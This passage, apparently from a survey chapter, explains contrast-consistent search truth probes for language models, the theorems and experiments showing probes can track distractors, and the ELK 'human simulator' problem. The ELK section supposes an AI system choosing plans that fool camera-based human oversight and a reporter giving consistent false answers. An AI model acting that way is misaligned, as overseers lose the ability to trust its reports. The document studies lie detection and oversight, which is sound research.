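The first two terms are large when the positions are spread out, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when A tends to be high where B is low, a loose form of consistency. The principal component therefore favours much the same directions as CCS, and in the 2022 experiments it was nearly as accurate, averaging 70.1 percent against 71.2 for CCS. Most of the success evidently came from the contrast pairs, which both methods use, and little from CCS's losses.

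Schouten and Bloem trained probes with only one of the two losses at a time. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence loss alone gave accuracies of 81 to 100 percent, and the consistency loss alone gave 60 to 70. The consistency-only probes still reached only 58 to 77 percent when the training was changed to stop them from settling on 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot.

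A feature is *salient* if it accounts for much of the variation, and both methods favour salient features. If a model represents its own belief and also what a typical human would believe, both representations will be consistent. The methods will then tend to find whichever is more salient, and neither formula ensures that this is the model's own belief.

The most salient difference between two answers may not concern truth. In the COPA dataset, the task is to choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. When Schouten and Bloem applied a related method to it, the top direction tracked whether an event was pleasant, separating "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry". The second direction predicted the right answer 70 percent of the time. The top principal component can go wrong even on simple facts. When Schouten and Bloem read activations over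 the full stop at the end of statements about cities, the top component was 51 percent accurate and the second 97 percent. CCS typically reached 98 percent on the same activations.

The choice of statements matters for the same reason. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applies CCS to matched safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". The researchers interpret the averaged score as an approximation of the model's belief. But these statements differ in social acceptability as well as truth, so a probe could separate them by either.

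### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of news articles, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, 60 percent for training and 40 percent for testing, with an average of nine prompts per dataset. For comparison, they used zero-shot prompting, which takes the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. Because some models favour one answer whatever the question, the researchers also calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until each answer came up half the time. Calibration raised the average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 percent. They used a probe trained on the true labels as a ceiling.

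The table gives average accuracy in percent. It omits the sixth model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot, calibrated | CCS | Top principal component | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
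| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot prompting by 4 points on average, though T5 alone accounts for more than half of that gain. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for zero-shot. Probes often worked on datasets they had not been trained on. Those trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy across datasets, so they had not simply learned a quirk of the reviews.

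CCS could also find information that was hard to get from a model's output. In one test with DeBERTa, Burns and colleagues put the answer in the middle of the prompt and read the activations and the output at the end, where the output should reveal little about the answer. CCS classified reviews with 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 71.6 percent using the output.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested more directly whether CCS could find knowledge that a model contradicts, by putting absurd questions and answers before the real question. One answer placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, and another said that telescopes work using beams from the eye. The researchers hoped the model would imitate these mistakes while still representing the right answer. In UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS accuracy rose slightly,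 from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The prefix did little harm to the other models' answers, so the contrast rests on UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues also report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model without leading it to imitate falsehoods. The result also depended on which part of the model they probed. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. CCS stayed accurate in the encoder, but in the decoder its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, much as the accuracy of the model's answers did.

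Even a clean result would have shown only that the probe does not read what the model is about to say, or what a speaker who gives absurd answers would say. It could not have distinguished the model's own belief from its prediction of human belief, because an ordinary person can also tell whether a film review is positive and knows that the Olympics were not on the moon.

Other methods that use no labels now do much better than CCS. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a model search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that it can predict from one another, then train it on those labels. With Llama 3.1 models, this gave 77 percent accuracy on maths solutions, 91 on questions about common misconceptions and 68 on which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. CCS reached 67, 63 and 53 percent, even with the best layer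 and the better of the two signs. The result on misconceptions suggests that the labels did not just follow popular belief, which should have done badly there, but labels that followed reference works would also have done well.

### How Christiano and Burns read the results

Paul Christiano, who had helped formulate the problem of eliciting knowledge that a model's answers leave out, liked the paper but drew more cautious conclusions from it than Burns did. He found it unsurprising that CCS could match zero-shot prompting, because a model about to answer "positive" probably has a clean internal feature close to that answer, and a probe that finds this feature reveals nothing beyond the model's answer. He was therefore most interested in how far CCS exceeded zero-shot prompting.

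Christiano estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between zero-shot prompting and the probe trained on labels. The averages suggest less. CCS closed 8.4 of the 20.9 points between the uncalibrated answers and the labelled probe, or 40 percent, and 4.0 of the 16.5 points for the calibrated answers, or 24 percent. Christiano thought that if the labelled probe just gave the model's honest answers, this would look like a negative result, because CCS would be missing much of what the model knew. But labels also teach a probe how a task is defined, such as what a dataset counts as implying something, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with knowledge. Burns replied that he had been surprised that unlabelled activations could match zero-shot prompting at all, because he would have expected to need labels to find the feature.

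Burns said the paper did not show that existing models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, that CCS can recover knowledge no human has, or that it can catch a model that is actively deceiving people. Above all, he said, it did not show that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He guessed that the truth-like features in the models of the time corresponded very roughly to what a human would say is true, and to nothing more. The results fit that guess, since people could answer the test questions.

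He expected more capable models to represent their own beliefs as well, and to have only a few truth-like features, so that further tests could pick out the right one. Roger cast doubt on how easy that would be. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones so that it could not reuse their directions. Accuracy fell only slightly from one probe to the next. In UnifiedQA, for example, the first probe scored 92 percent and the second 91.

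These 20 directions may all have been picking up parts of the same distinction, rather than 20 different sets of beliefs. Burns asked how many of them were functionally equivalent, and Roger found that after he removed a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false activation, new probes did no better than chance. Testing whether any two directions represented different beliefs would require comparing them on questions where the model and a human disagree, which Roger's datasets were not designed to contain.

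## Why consistency does not single out the model's knowledge

Burns's hope that CCS would pick out the model's own belief depended on few features meeting its requirements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any way of sorting a set of questions into "Yes" and "No", some probe produces that sorting with zero CCS loss. They also trained probes that sorted film reviews by an irrelevant word, or by the stated opinion of a character called Alice.

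Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had wanted CCS to work. In a commentary on their paper, they say they spent a lot of time trying to turn CCS into a deception detector that would compare a model's knowledge with its output.

### Two theorems about the losses

The first theorem covers any rule h that gives each question a 1 or a 0, even if h has nothing to do with the right answer. For every such rule, some probe has zero CCS loss and answers "Yes" to exactly the questions where h is 1.

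The proof constructs the probe. It scores the "Yes" version of each question h and the "No" version 1 − h:

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

Substituting these scores into the two losses gives

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

L_confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h must be 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The averaged estimate that "Yes" is right comes to

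p̃ = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

and the probe therefore answers "Yes" wherever h is 1.

For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it contains an odd number.

| Question | Right answer | Letters | Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Total loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
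| Is Rome in Italy? | Yes | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Rome in France? | No | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This probe gets two of the four questions right, no better than guessing, but its loss is as low as a perfect truth probe's. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and by the theorem, a zero-loss probe exists for each.

To reach zero consistency loss, the probe in the table has to combine the number of letters in the question with the answer. It gives a 1 to "Yes" after a question with an even number of letters and to "No" after a question with an odd number. The letter count alone isn't enough, because both versions of "Are cats mammals?" contain the same question. A probe that gave a 1 to every question with an even number of letters would score both versions 1, and its loss would also be 1.

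Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because σ only approaches those values. The second theorem covers probes with any scores. By this theorem, for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that has exactly the same loss and sorts the questions that way.

To build it, keep the old scores wherever the old probe already gives the answer you want. Everywhere else, replace each score s by 1 − s. If the old probe scored "Is Rome in Italy?" at 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the new one scores it at 0.1 and 0.8. The averaged estimate changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, here from 0.85 to 0.15, so the answer flips from "Yes" to "No". (An exact tie at 0.5 would not flip, but trained probes almost never produce one.) The consistency loss stays the same:

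[(1 − p⁺) − (1 − (1 − p⁻))]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]² = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

The original confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01 in the example, because it rewards scores near 0 and ignores scores near 1. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this asymmetry, which is also why the best constant score is 0.4 and not 0.5. They replace the loss with a symmetric one, which they also use in their experiments:

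L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

Flipping the scores only rearranges the four numbers inside the brackets. In the example, they are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 before and after the flip, so the loss stays at 0.01. A low loss by itself is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth, because for every other way of answering the questions, some probe has the same loss.

Both theorems show only that such probes exist. A CCS probe can produce the scores in the table only if some weighted sum of activations tracks the combination of letter count and answer. The theorems also do not show that training would find such a probe if it were available.

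Requiring a probe to be linear rules out little on the training questions. An activation from GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, and 600 questions supply only 1,200 activations, so a linear probe can usually fit almost any mix of answers to them. But a probe that had only fitted the letter counts of those questions would do no better than chance on new ones. To do well on new questions, it has to read something the model represents in the same way across questions.

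Experiments have to settle which of these features a CCS probe finds, since the losses give no theoretical reason to expect knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with those who do expect it, because nobody has given a theoretical reason why linear probes should find knowledge and not many other things.

### How an irrelevant word can behave like truth

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a word to the end of prompts about film reviews, after the answer "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" for half the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both prompts in a contrast pair ended with the same word, but many CCS probes sorted the reviews by that word.

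One reader of the commentary found this result baffling, because a probe that detects "Banana" should give both halves of a pair the same score, which CCS penalises heavily. An author replied that the probes detect a combination of the word and the answer, as in the first theorem. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) work out how this could happen in a linear probe in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*.

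The combination in question is an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Let the first condition be that the answer is "positive", and the second that the last word is "Shed". Suppose the model represents their exclusive-or along a direction of its own, at 1 when it is true and −1 when it is false. The texts then have these positions:

| Last word | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | Difference |
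|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Centring, which is meant to remove the effect of the answer word, changes nothing here because the "positive" and "negative" versions each already average 0, with half at 1 and half at −1. The differences are 2 and −2, the same as those truth produced in the earlier cat example. A probe along this direction gets low loss and classifies every Banana review as positive and every Shed review as negative.

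In this task, truth also combines the answer with a property of the question, because a text is true if its answer matches the sentiment of the review. The author who replied to the puzzled reader pointed out that it is therefore unclear how further normalisation could remove the unwanted combinations without also removing truth.

The same author suggested that a model might represent whether exactly one of "positive" and "Shed" is present because this makes other computations easy. If a model has separate directions for A, for B and for their exclusive-or X, a weighted sum of the three plus a constant can give any yes-or-no function of A and B. For example, "A and B" is ½ (A + B − X). The team had seen such directions in activation plots that they left out of the paper, but the author did not claim that models always work this way. Laurito and colleagues cite later evidence from Samuel Marks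 that models do represent the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features.

The reader objected that if this were common, labelled probes should fail whenever some background feature changed between training and testing, and they usually don't. The author replied that a plain feature is normally more prominent than its combinations with other features, so a labelled probe finds the plain feature. CCS is unusual because centring removes the plain feature for the answer word but leaves its combinations.

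### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues also used; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. On each model, they compared CCS with the top principal component and with k-means, which splits the activation differences into two clusters. They also trained a probe on labels to estimate the highest accuracy a probe could reach.

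They trained CCS from 50 random starts and reported every run, whereas the original recipe keeps only the run with the lowest loss. The proportions of runs below therefore show how often training arrives at a feature, not which probe the original recipe would have kept.

With ordinary prompts on Chinchilla, all three methods that work without labels classified film reviews accurately. When each prompt ended in "Banana" or "Shed", their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50 percent. The principal component, k-means and many CCS runs instead sorted the reviews by the added word, with 100 percent accuracy.

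The effect of the added word varied by dataset and model. In DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a passage from two options, the right option was more salient in Chinchilla's activations than the added word. The principal component and k-means still did well there, while CCS sometimes found the right option and sometimes the added word. The added words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL.

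The second experiment used a more natural distraction than ending prompts with "Banana". The prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives a review, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It ends with the question "What do you think?" and the reply "I think it is" plus either "positive" or "negative". On Chinchilla, the unlabelled methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The effect appeared with a single mention of her opinion on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but only with several mentions on T5-FLAN-XXL.

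Farquhar and colleagues warn that the CCS probe may only detect whether two words match, rather than a belief the model attributes to Alice. If Alice thinks the review is "positive", only the "positive" version repeats her word. Matching is the opposite of exclusive-or, so Laurito and colleagues' account could explain the result even if the model represented nobody's opinion. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by expressing Alice's view in other words, for example by writing that she walked out halfway through.

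Even if the probe does read an opinion, it might be that of the speaker who continues "I think it is", rather than Alice's. The prompt says that everyone copies Alice, so this speaker should too. A probe for the speaker's beliefs would then give the same scores as a probe for Alice's.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on six smaller models and found a weaker effect. In Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion reduced the average accuracy of CCS on sentiment to 56 percent, but only a few of the probes predicted her opinion instead, and most predicted neither reliably.

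The third experiment leaves Alice's opinion unstated. The prompt shows her choosing the topic of each of three passages. In the altered version, she gives the wrong answer whenever the topic is a company, and the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism. A fourth passage follows, ending with "Alice says" and one of the two choices. Half of these test passages are about companies. Farquhar and colleagues fixed the sign of each probe using only the other half, on which Alice is reliable. A probe that agreed with her throughout would then be accurate on other topics and wrong about nearly every company.

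Almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave this result. Word matching can't explain it, because Alice hasn't yet given an opinion on the test passage. The principal component and k-means mostly identified the right topic, although plots of the activations showed that they too had changed with the prompt.

This result is harder to interpret because of how the prompt ends. A text ending in "Alice says" and a choice is a true report if Alice would make that choice, whatever the passage is about. A probe whose output matches her choices about companies could therefore be tracking whether the report is true or whether it is a likely continuation of the pattern.

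Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three smaller models. In Mistral-7B, none of the probes was close to being wrong about every company. The model's answers did follow Alice's habit, however. The accuracy of its output on companies fell from 96 percent with the ordinary prompt to 39 percent with the altered one, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 97 to 17 percent. So in Mistral-7B at least, CCS recovered the right topic from a model whose output was usually wrong about it, which is what Burns and colleagues had designed it to do. Laurito and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Chinchilla is about ten times larger and represents Alice's bias more saliently.

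Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment. They wrote statements that suggested a political stance associated with certain mistaken beliefs and looked for CCS probes that had picked up those beliefs, but found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them still thought it about 90 to 95 percent likely that CCS can find other people's beliefs, though less likely than they had thought before. Together, the experiments clearly show that CCS can find something other than the truth about the question, but they provide much weaker evidence that it can find another person's belief.

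### Sensitivity to wording

The distractions so far were deliberate, but a researcher could also change the result by accident through the choice of prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether a proposed answer was true or false. The second first told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed the same instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was higher with either form of the instruction than without it, especially for the principal component and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models.

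An instruction to read questions literally can change which answers count as right, so Farquhar and colleagues' argument that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such wording is a little too strong. But a similar test by Laurito and colleagues suggests that most of the difference comes from salience. They used CommonClaim, another dataset with many misleading statements, because they considered too many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. On Mistral-7B, the top principal component was 66 percent accurate with the default prompt and 79 percent with either form of the instruction. CCS rose from 66 to 73 percent with the plain instruction and to 76 percent with the professor version. A probe trained on labels reached 81 percent with all three prompts. The default prompt therefore made the right answers harder to find without labels, but no harder to read with them.

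In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger found the same pattern in GPT-J. Adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate on the last layer's activations but did not affect a probe trained with labels. CCS was more accurate on activations from eight layers earlier. Roger also found some evidence in favour of CCS. A single probe trained on all his datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each one, so it had probably found something the datasets share.

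In the fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS's losses contribute anything beyond what the contrast pairs already provide. They counted how often CCS and the top principal component gave the same answer. Two methods that are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of questions. In every case they examined, CCS and the principal component agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. This is weak evidence, because any two methods tend to fail on the same hard questions. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that the losses add little. On Chinchilla, k-means did about as well as CCS or better, and its results varied far less between runs. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with noticing how little CCS gained over simpler methods in the 2022 results.

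Some probes don't find even a truth-like feature, so the question of whose belief they read does not arise. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* reports that Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's labelled probe on LLaMA-30B, and that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. *Truth is universal* recounts that classifiers trained on plain statements did not carry over to statements containing "not". A feature that fails on such statements isn't truth-like. CCS sometimes found features uncorrelated with truth. Its consistency loss compares the answers "Yes" and "No" to the same question, so a probe can satisfy it without handling a "not" inside the statement.

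### Removing the distractions

If the problem is that a distracting word combines with the answer, one remedy is to centre the Banana reviews and the Shed reviews separately. Among the Banana reviews, every "positive" version lies at 1 along the exclusive-or direction and every "negative" version at −1. Subtracting the "positive" average from the "positive" versions and the "negative" average from the "negative" versions leaves 0 for both, which removes the contrast. Differences in sentiment remain because some Banana reviews are favourable and others are not.

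A researcher may not know what the distraction is, so Laurito and colleagues propose *cluster normalisation*, which finds the groups automatically. The method averages the two activations in each contrast pair, which should cancel anything that differs between the halves, including truth, and keep what they share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, and the researcher centres and rescales each group separately before training the probe. At test time, Laurito and colleagues use ordinary centring, since new questions may not belong to any of the groups.

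The table gives accuracy on sentiment in percent, for Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The method also helped on most of the other models, though not on Phi-2 when the distraction was Alice's opinion. It barely changed the effect of prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues say that the method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from that of someone it is simulating.

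Cluster normalisation removes a contrast that is the same for every pair in a group. Alice's bias against companies does not produce such a contrast, because even if all the company passages formed one group, her answer would be the first choice for some of them and the second for others. A feature for her answer would therefore remain after normalisation, and so would features for popular belief and truth, for the same reason.

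Schouten and Bloem address a different weakness of CCS, its dependence on random starts. They recast CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix problem that can be solved exactly, and get similar accuracy. The solution is a ranked list of directions, so a researcher no longer gets the Banana direction on one run and the sentiment direction on the next. The researcher still has to decide which direction represents the model's own belief.

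### Harder tests in 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions, using Llama 3.1 8B. Their first task presents a school maths problem with two solutions, only one of them correct, and asks whether the first is better. They then either mentioned in the prompt that a professor had given one solution's answer, added extra punctuation to one solution, or put one solution in an unusual tense. They chose the solution at random each time, so none of these features gave any clue to the right answer.

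The professor's answer reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and the change of tense left most within 2. Canavan and colleagues infer that the professor's agreement is the most salient of the three features to the model.

The professor also differs from the punctuation because a professor's word is normally evidence. A model that struggles with a problem might reasonably become more confident in the professor's answer. A probe that then moved towards that answer would be less accurate, but it could still be reading the model's own belief correctly. Its accuracy alone wouldn't show whether it was reading the model's belief or the professor's.

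Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal component on the maths problems with a professor. This may be because the professor gives a different number each time, so the prompts may not form clear groups like those ending in "Banana" and "Shed".

Canavan and colleagues' second test used political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a claim was left-wing, the answers from all the methods matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, as they should. With a prompt about whether the claim was factually correct, the answers from nearly all the methods still matched the leaning labels better. A model of this size may not know whether many of these claims are correct, in which case truth was unlikely to be the more salient feature. The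 result is still worrying because a researcher without labels could not tell that the probe was tracking leaning instead of accuracy.

A third dataset, of comments from a news site, gave similar results. Canavan and colleagues asked whether comments were sexually explicit, but with all but one method, the answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexual explicitness. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly feeds the model's own earlier answers back to it as examples.

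They also tried two kinds of remedy. The first, *easy-to-hard generalisation*, trains a probe with labels on an easy task and applies it to the hard one. Their easy task was to judge which of two numbers is larger. They tested this method on its own and in a hybrid that adds the labelled loss on the easy task to the CCS loss on the hard one. In the hybrid, the CCS loss is meant to find salient features of the hard task, and the labels are meant to exclude those unrelated to truth.

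The second remedy, *ensembling*, combines many probes in case the most salient direction is the wrong one. Canavan and colleagues took either random directions or the leading principal components, 128 or 256 at a time, and added up their scores. One version goes through the probes in turn and reverses any that disagrees with the running total on most questions, so that they don't cancel out. Another gives each probe a weight according to its AUROC on the easy task:

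weight ∝ exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1]

With this formula, a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

Neither remedy was reliable. When the prompt asked about accuracy, only ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. This suggests that a direction for accuracy was present but not the most salient. The ensembles did not solve the problem with the comments, where their answers still matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

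Labels from an easy task, such as comparing 7 with 12, could in principle rule out that a probe reads political leaning, because knowing whether a claim is left-wing doesn't help with the task. But they can't rule out that it reads the model's prediction of what humans believe, because people get such comparisons right too. Farquhar and colleagues expect any method that relies on consistency to face this difficulty, because other people's beliefs are consistent in much the same way as the model's own.

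## The human simulator: why a probe might report what people would believe

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published a year before CCS, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the difficulty of separating what a model knows from what it expects people to believe. They wanted a way to train an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its trainers can't check. For every training method they considered, they found a situation in which the system could learn to report what people would believe instead.

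### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond with traps, sensors and machinery too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system's main component is a predictor, a model that takes the vault's camera footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system predicts a video for each of many plans and carries out a plan whose video people would rate highly.

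Some plans make the video look good without keeping the diamond safe. For instance, a plan might let a thief block the camera with a screen that shows a picture of the diamond on its pedestal, and then carry the diamond away. People who watch the predicted video will approve of the plan. Extra cameras would make this harder, but a system that searches through enough plans may find one that fakes the view from every camera.

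The predictor got the video right, though, and it could hardly have done so without representing the screen, because once the screen is up, the picture no longer depends on what happens in the room. In this sense the predictor knows about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they consider only clear cases, in which the question is about something concrete, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model relies on the relevant fact to do its task well.

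To get at this knowledge, they add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A truth probe is a very small reporter. The obvious way to train a reporter is to use scenes simple enough for people to be confident about what happened, and hope it also answers honestly about scenes people can't follow.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

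Suppose people and the predictor both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities, but the variables differ. A person's network has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's network has a variable for each point in space, which records what is there.

The *direct translator* searches the predictor's points for the diamond, then picks the matching value in the person's network. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor's state and infers what a person who saw them would conclude.

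| Scene | Video | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond on pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief puts up a screen, which slips | Picture of diamond, then empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen | Diamond on pedestal | No reliable label | Gone | Safe |

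Only the first three scenes are suitable for training. Write H(v, a) for the label that a person gives after seeing video v and actions a, and count a reporter R's errors on the training scenes:

errors(R) = the number of scenes i for which R(zᵢ) ≠ H(vᵢ, aᵢ)

where zᵢ is the predictor's internal state. The simulator computes H itself, so it makes no errors. The translator makes one error for each scene in which the person's label differs from what the predictor represents. If there are no such scenes, the two reporters tie. If the video fooled the labellers in 5 scenes out of 1,000, the translator makes 5 errors and the simulator none.

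A human simulator would bring back the original problem. The system would look for plans after which the simulator reports that the diamond is safe, and these include every plan that fools people.

### The argument and its premises

The argument can be set out as five premises:

1. The labels come from human judgement.
2. The model's internal state contains what a reporter needs to predict that judgement.
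3. On questions that people can label reliably, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.
4. Nothing else in the training data favours the translator.
5. Once the model's concepts differ enough from human ones, the simulator may be the simpler function, so a preference for simple functions need not favour the translator either.

If all five hold, training can produce a human simulator, but it won't necessarily do so. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work in the worst case, and reject a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, acknowledges in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for outside solutions, that such failures "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

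### Better labels and better-informed people

Labels can come from someone who knows more than the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will call the diamond safe, contradicting the operator's label.

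However, a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, would agree with the operator. It would still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no person understands. Similarly, when AI assistants help people learn more before they label the scenes, the labels improve, but the reporter could then be simulating a better-informed person. Christiano and colleagues also consider letting people adopt whatever concepts best predict the video, but those concepts might include nothing recognisable as a diamond, so people could no longer label the scenes.

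Measurement can supply labels that nobody would have guessed. A chemist who finds that a new compound dissolves in water can use the result to rule out a probe for what people believed before the experiment, but not one for what they would believe after seeing the result. This hardly matters for solubility, since the result is reliable, but it does matter when something can interfere with the measurement, as the thief does with the camera.

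*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's ability to simulate its evaluators. The method trains a language model under a range of evaluation standards, from weak to strong, and tells it which standard applies. In deployment, the model is asked for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. An ideal evaluator would believe whatever is true, so a model that extrapolated correctly would have to use everything it knew. But a model that extrapolated only to what a very well-informed person would approve might fit the training data equally well.

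### Do models copy the people who label their data?

Training on human writing rewards a model for predicting what people will think, so the second premise is plausible for language models. But this doesn't mean that training on human labels will make a model or a probe reproduce human mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested something similar with small models in place of people. The researchers trained a stronger model from the GPT-4 family on a weak model's labels, mistakes included. They took the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels, and measured how much of it the strong model closed. A strong model that copied the weak model perfectly would close none of it. On standard language tasks, the largest models often closed more than half. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, they closed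 only about 10 percent.

The strong models did copy some mistakes. They often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right. If a supervisor is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and the strong model agrees with it on 80 percent, they must share mistakes on at least 10 percent. When the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct answers also often rose at first and then fell during training, a sign that it was starting to fit the supervisor's errors.

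Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones. This is evidence against the view that a capable model will inevitably simulate whoever labels its data. But nobody had trained these students to predict smaller models, whereas language models learn to predict people from vast amounts of text. The researchers point out that future models may therefore imitate human errors much more easily, and that the results of this experiment may be too optimistic.

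### Ties, mistakes and consistency

Mistakes in the labels would make the simulator fit them better than the other reporter does, but only if the mistakes are predictable. Neither reporter can predict when a labeller will accidentally press the wrong key. But if labellers always believe a convincing screen, the simulator can learn to give the same wrong answer.

Christiano and colleagues think that careful labelling could deal with much of this. A trainer could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and an AI critic could point out ways in which the person might be wrong. If 10,000 scenes are enough to train the reporter, an error rate far below 1 in 10,000 would probably leave no mistakes among them. They worry more about what happens with perfect labels. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that such labels don't favour the truth over what the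 questioner thinks is true, so which of the two the reporter learns to give may be as arbitrary as a coin flip.

The tie concerns scenes taken one at a time, so a trainer could also compare answers across scenes. If two scenes have nearly identical actions but the screen slips in only one, a reporter that describes tampering only in that scene looks suspicious. This check goes beyond CCS's requirement that "Yes" and "No" get opposite scores, which a human simulator can easily meet. However, Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could learn to give false answers that are consistent across all the scenes a person might compare. They leave open whether this would take more computation than answering honestly.

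### Which reporter is simpler?

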